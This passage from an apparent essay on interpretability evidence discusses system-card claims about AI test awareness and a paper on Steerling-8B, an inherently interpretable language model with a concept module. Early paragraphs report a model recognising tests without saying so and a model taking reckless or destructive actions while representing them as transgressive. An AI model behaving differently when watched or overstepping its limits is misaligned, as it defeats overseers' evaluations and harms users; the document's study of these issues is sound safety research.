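Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from that card in which Anthropic reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it says it is being tested. Anthropic qualifies this result because internal and external analysis suggested that the model can often recognise a test without saying so. This is a sound use of the evidence, even though nobody has shown that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. If the model may be able to recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

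Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In the model's June 2026 card, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This claim goes beyond decodability, since a model could represent an action as forbidden, in the way that it represents a word as a noun, without being aware of it. Only an intervention could show whether the awareness influenced the actions.

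Outside readers have questioned whether the cards conclude too much. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card's candour about its limits but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. It raises concerns that Anthropic underestimates test awareness and that the AI evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, since they come largely from the same family as the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

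### Training readable concepts into the model

A developer who wants a readable intermediate record can also build one into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model. The paper argues that read-outs made after training are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training requires the model to support them.

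They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires its scores to predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. If $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in a word's output score and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the attribution predicts, then

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the permitted error. The second condition, validity, requires the change to be of a kind that the model met in training. A probe can fail on agreement by decoding something that the model ignores, and deleting words can fail on validity by producing unnatural text.

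Steerling learns to fill in blanked-out words, so blanking a word to test its influence is a change that it knows from training. To explain an output in terms of concepts, it has an extra module between the transformer and the output layer. The module splits the hidden state into a part $\hat{k}$ made of named concepts, a part $\hat{u}$ made of concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The score of a word $y$ is then an exact sum:

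$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for the word. Everything that reaches Steerling's output layer belongs to one of these three parts, whereas in translators with supervised alignment heads, the other heads could bypass the readable one. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles. The developers extracted these from millions of documents and used them to label the training text.

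Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction by adding up the absolute sizes of the terms:

$$\text{concept share} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The average share was 0.876 before the model learned to follow instructions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people can read 88% of a prediction. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder contributed 2, 5 and −1, the share would be $7/8 = 0.875$, but the named concepts would account for only $2/8$. Dropping the remainder would have forced the share to 1, but in the developers' tests this harmed the model's abilities too much.

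A concept's name can also be incomplete. If "sports" carries information about gender too, its score will correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but an auditor who reads the name will not learn that gender played a part. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and designed the training to reduce it. An AI judge gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 for how well each concept's name matched the words most closely tied to it.

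The module also explains only the last step. An auditor can see that a concept raised a word's score, but not how an ordinary transformer computed that concept's activation. In pipeline terms, Steerling has one partly readable record just before the output, and no parse or alignment from earlier steps. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

Correcting the output through the concepts was harder than reading them. After the main training, the developers could not activate about a third of the less common concepts, however strongly they tried. Further training, which included examples of such edits, improved the results. On scales from 0 to 2, the presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the text from 0.97 to 1.06. In the earlier version of the model, describing the concept in a prompt had produced less of the concept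 (0.91) but much better text (1.59).

It is harder to measure how much the concept module reduces ability. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The other models, all open models from 2023 and 2024, were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling, so these gaps do not isolate the module's effect.

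Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module and found that it had a small effect on how performance improves with computation. This effect did not grow with scale. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be a smaller share of a larger model. The developers also had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts, work that probing an existing model does not require.
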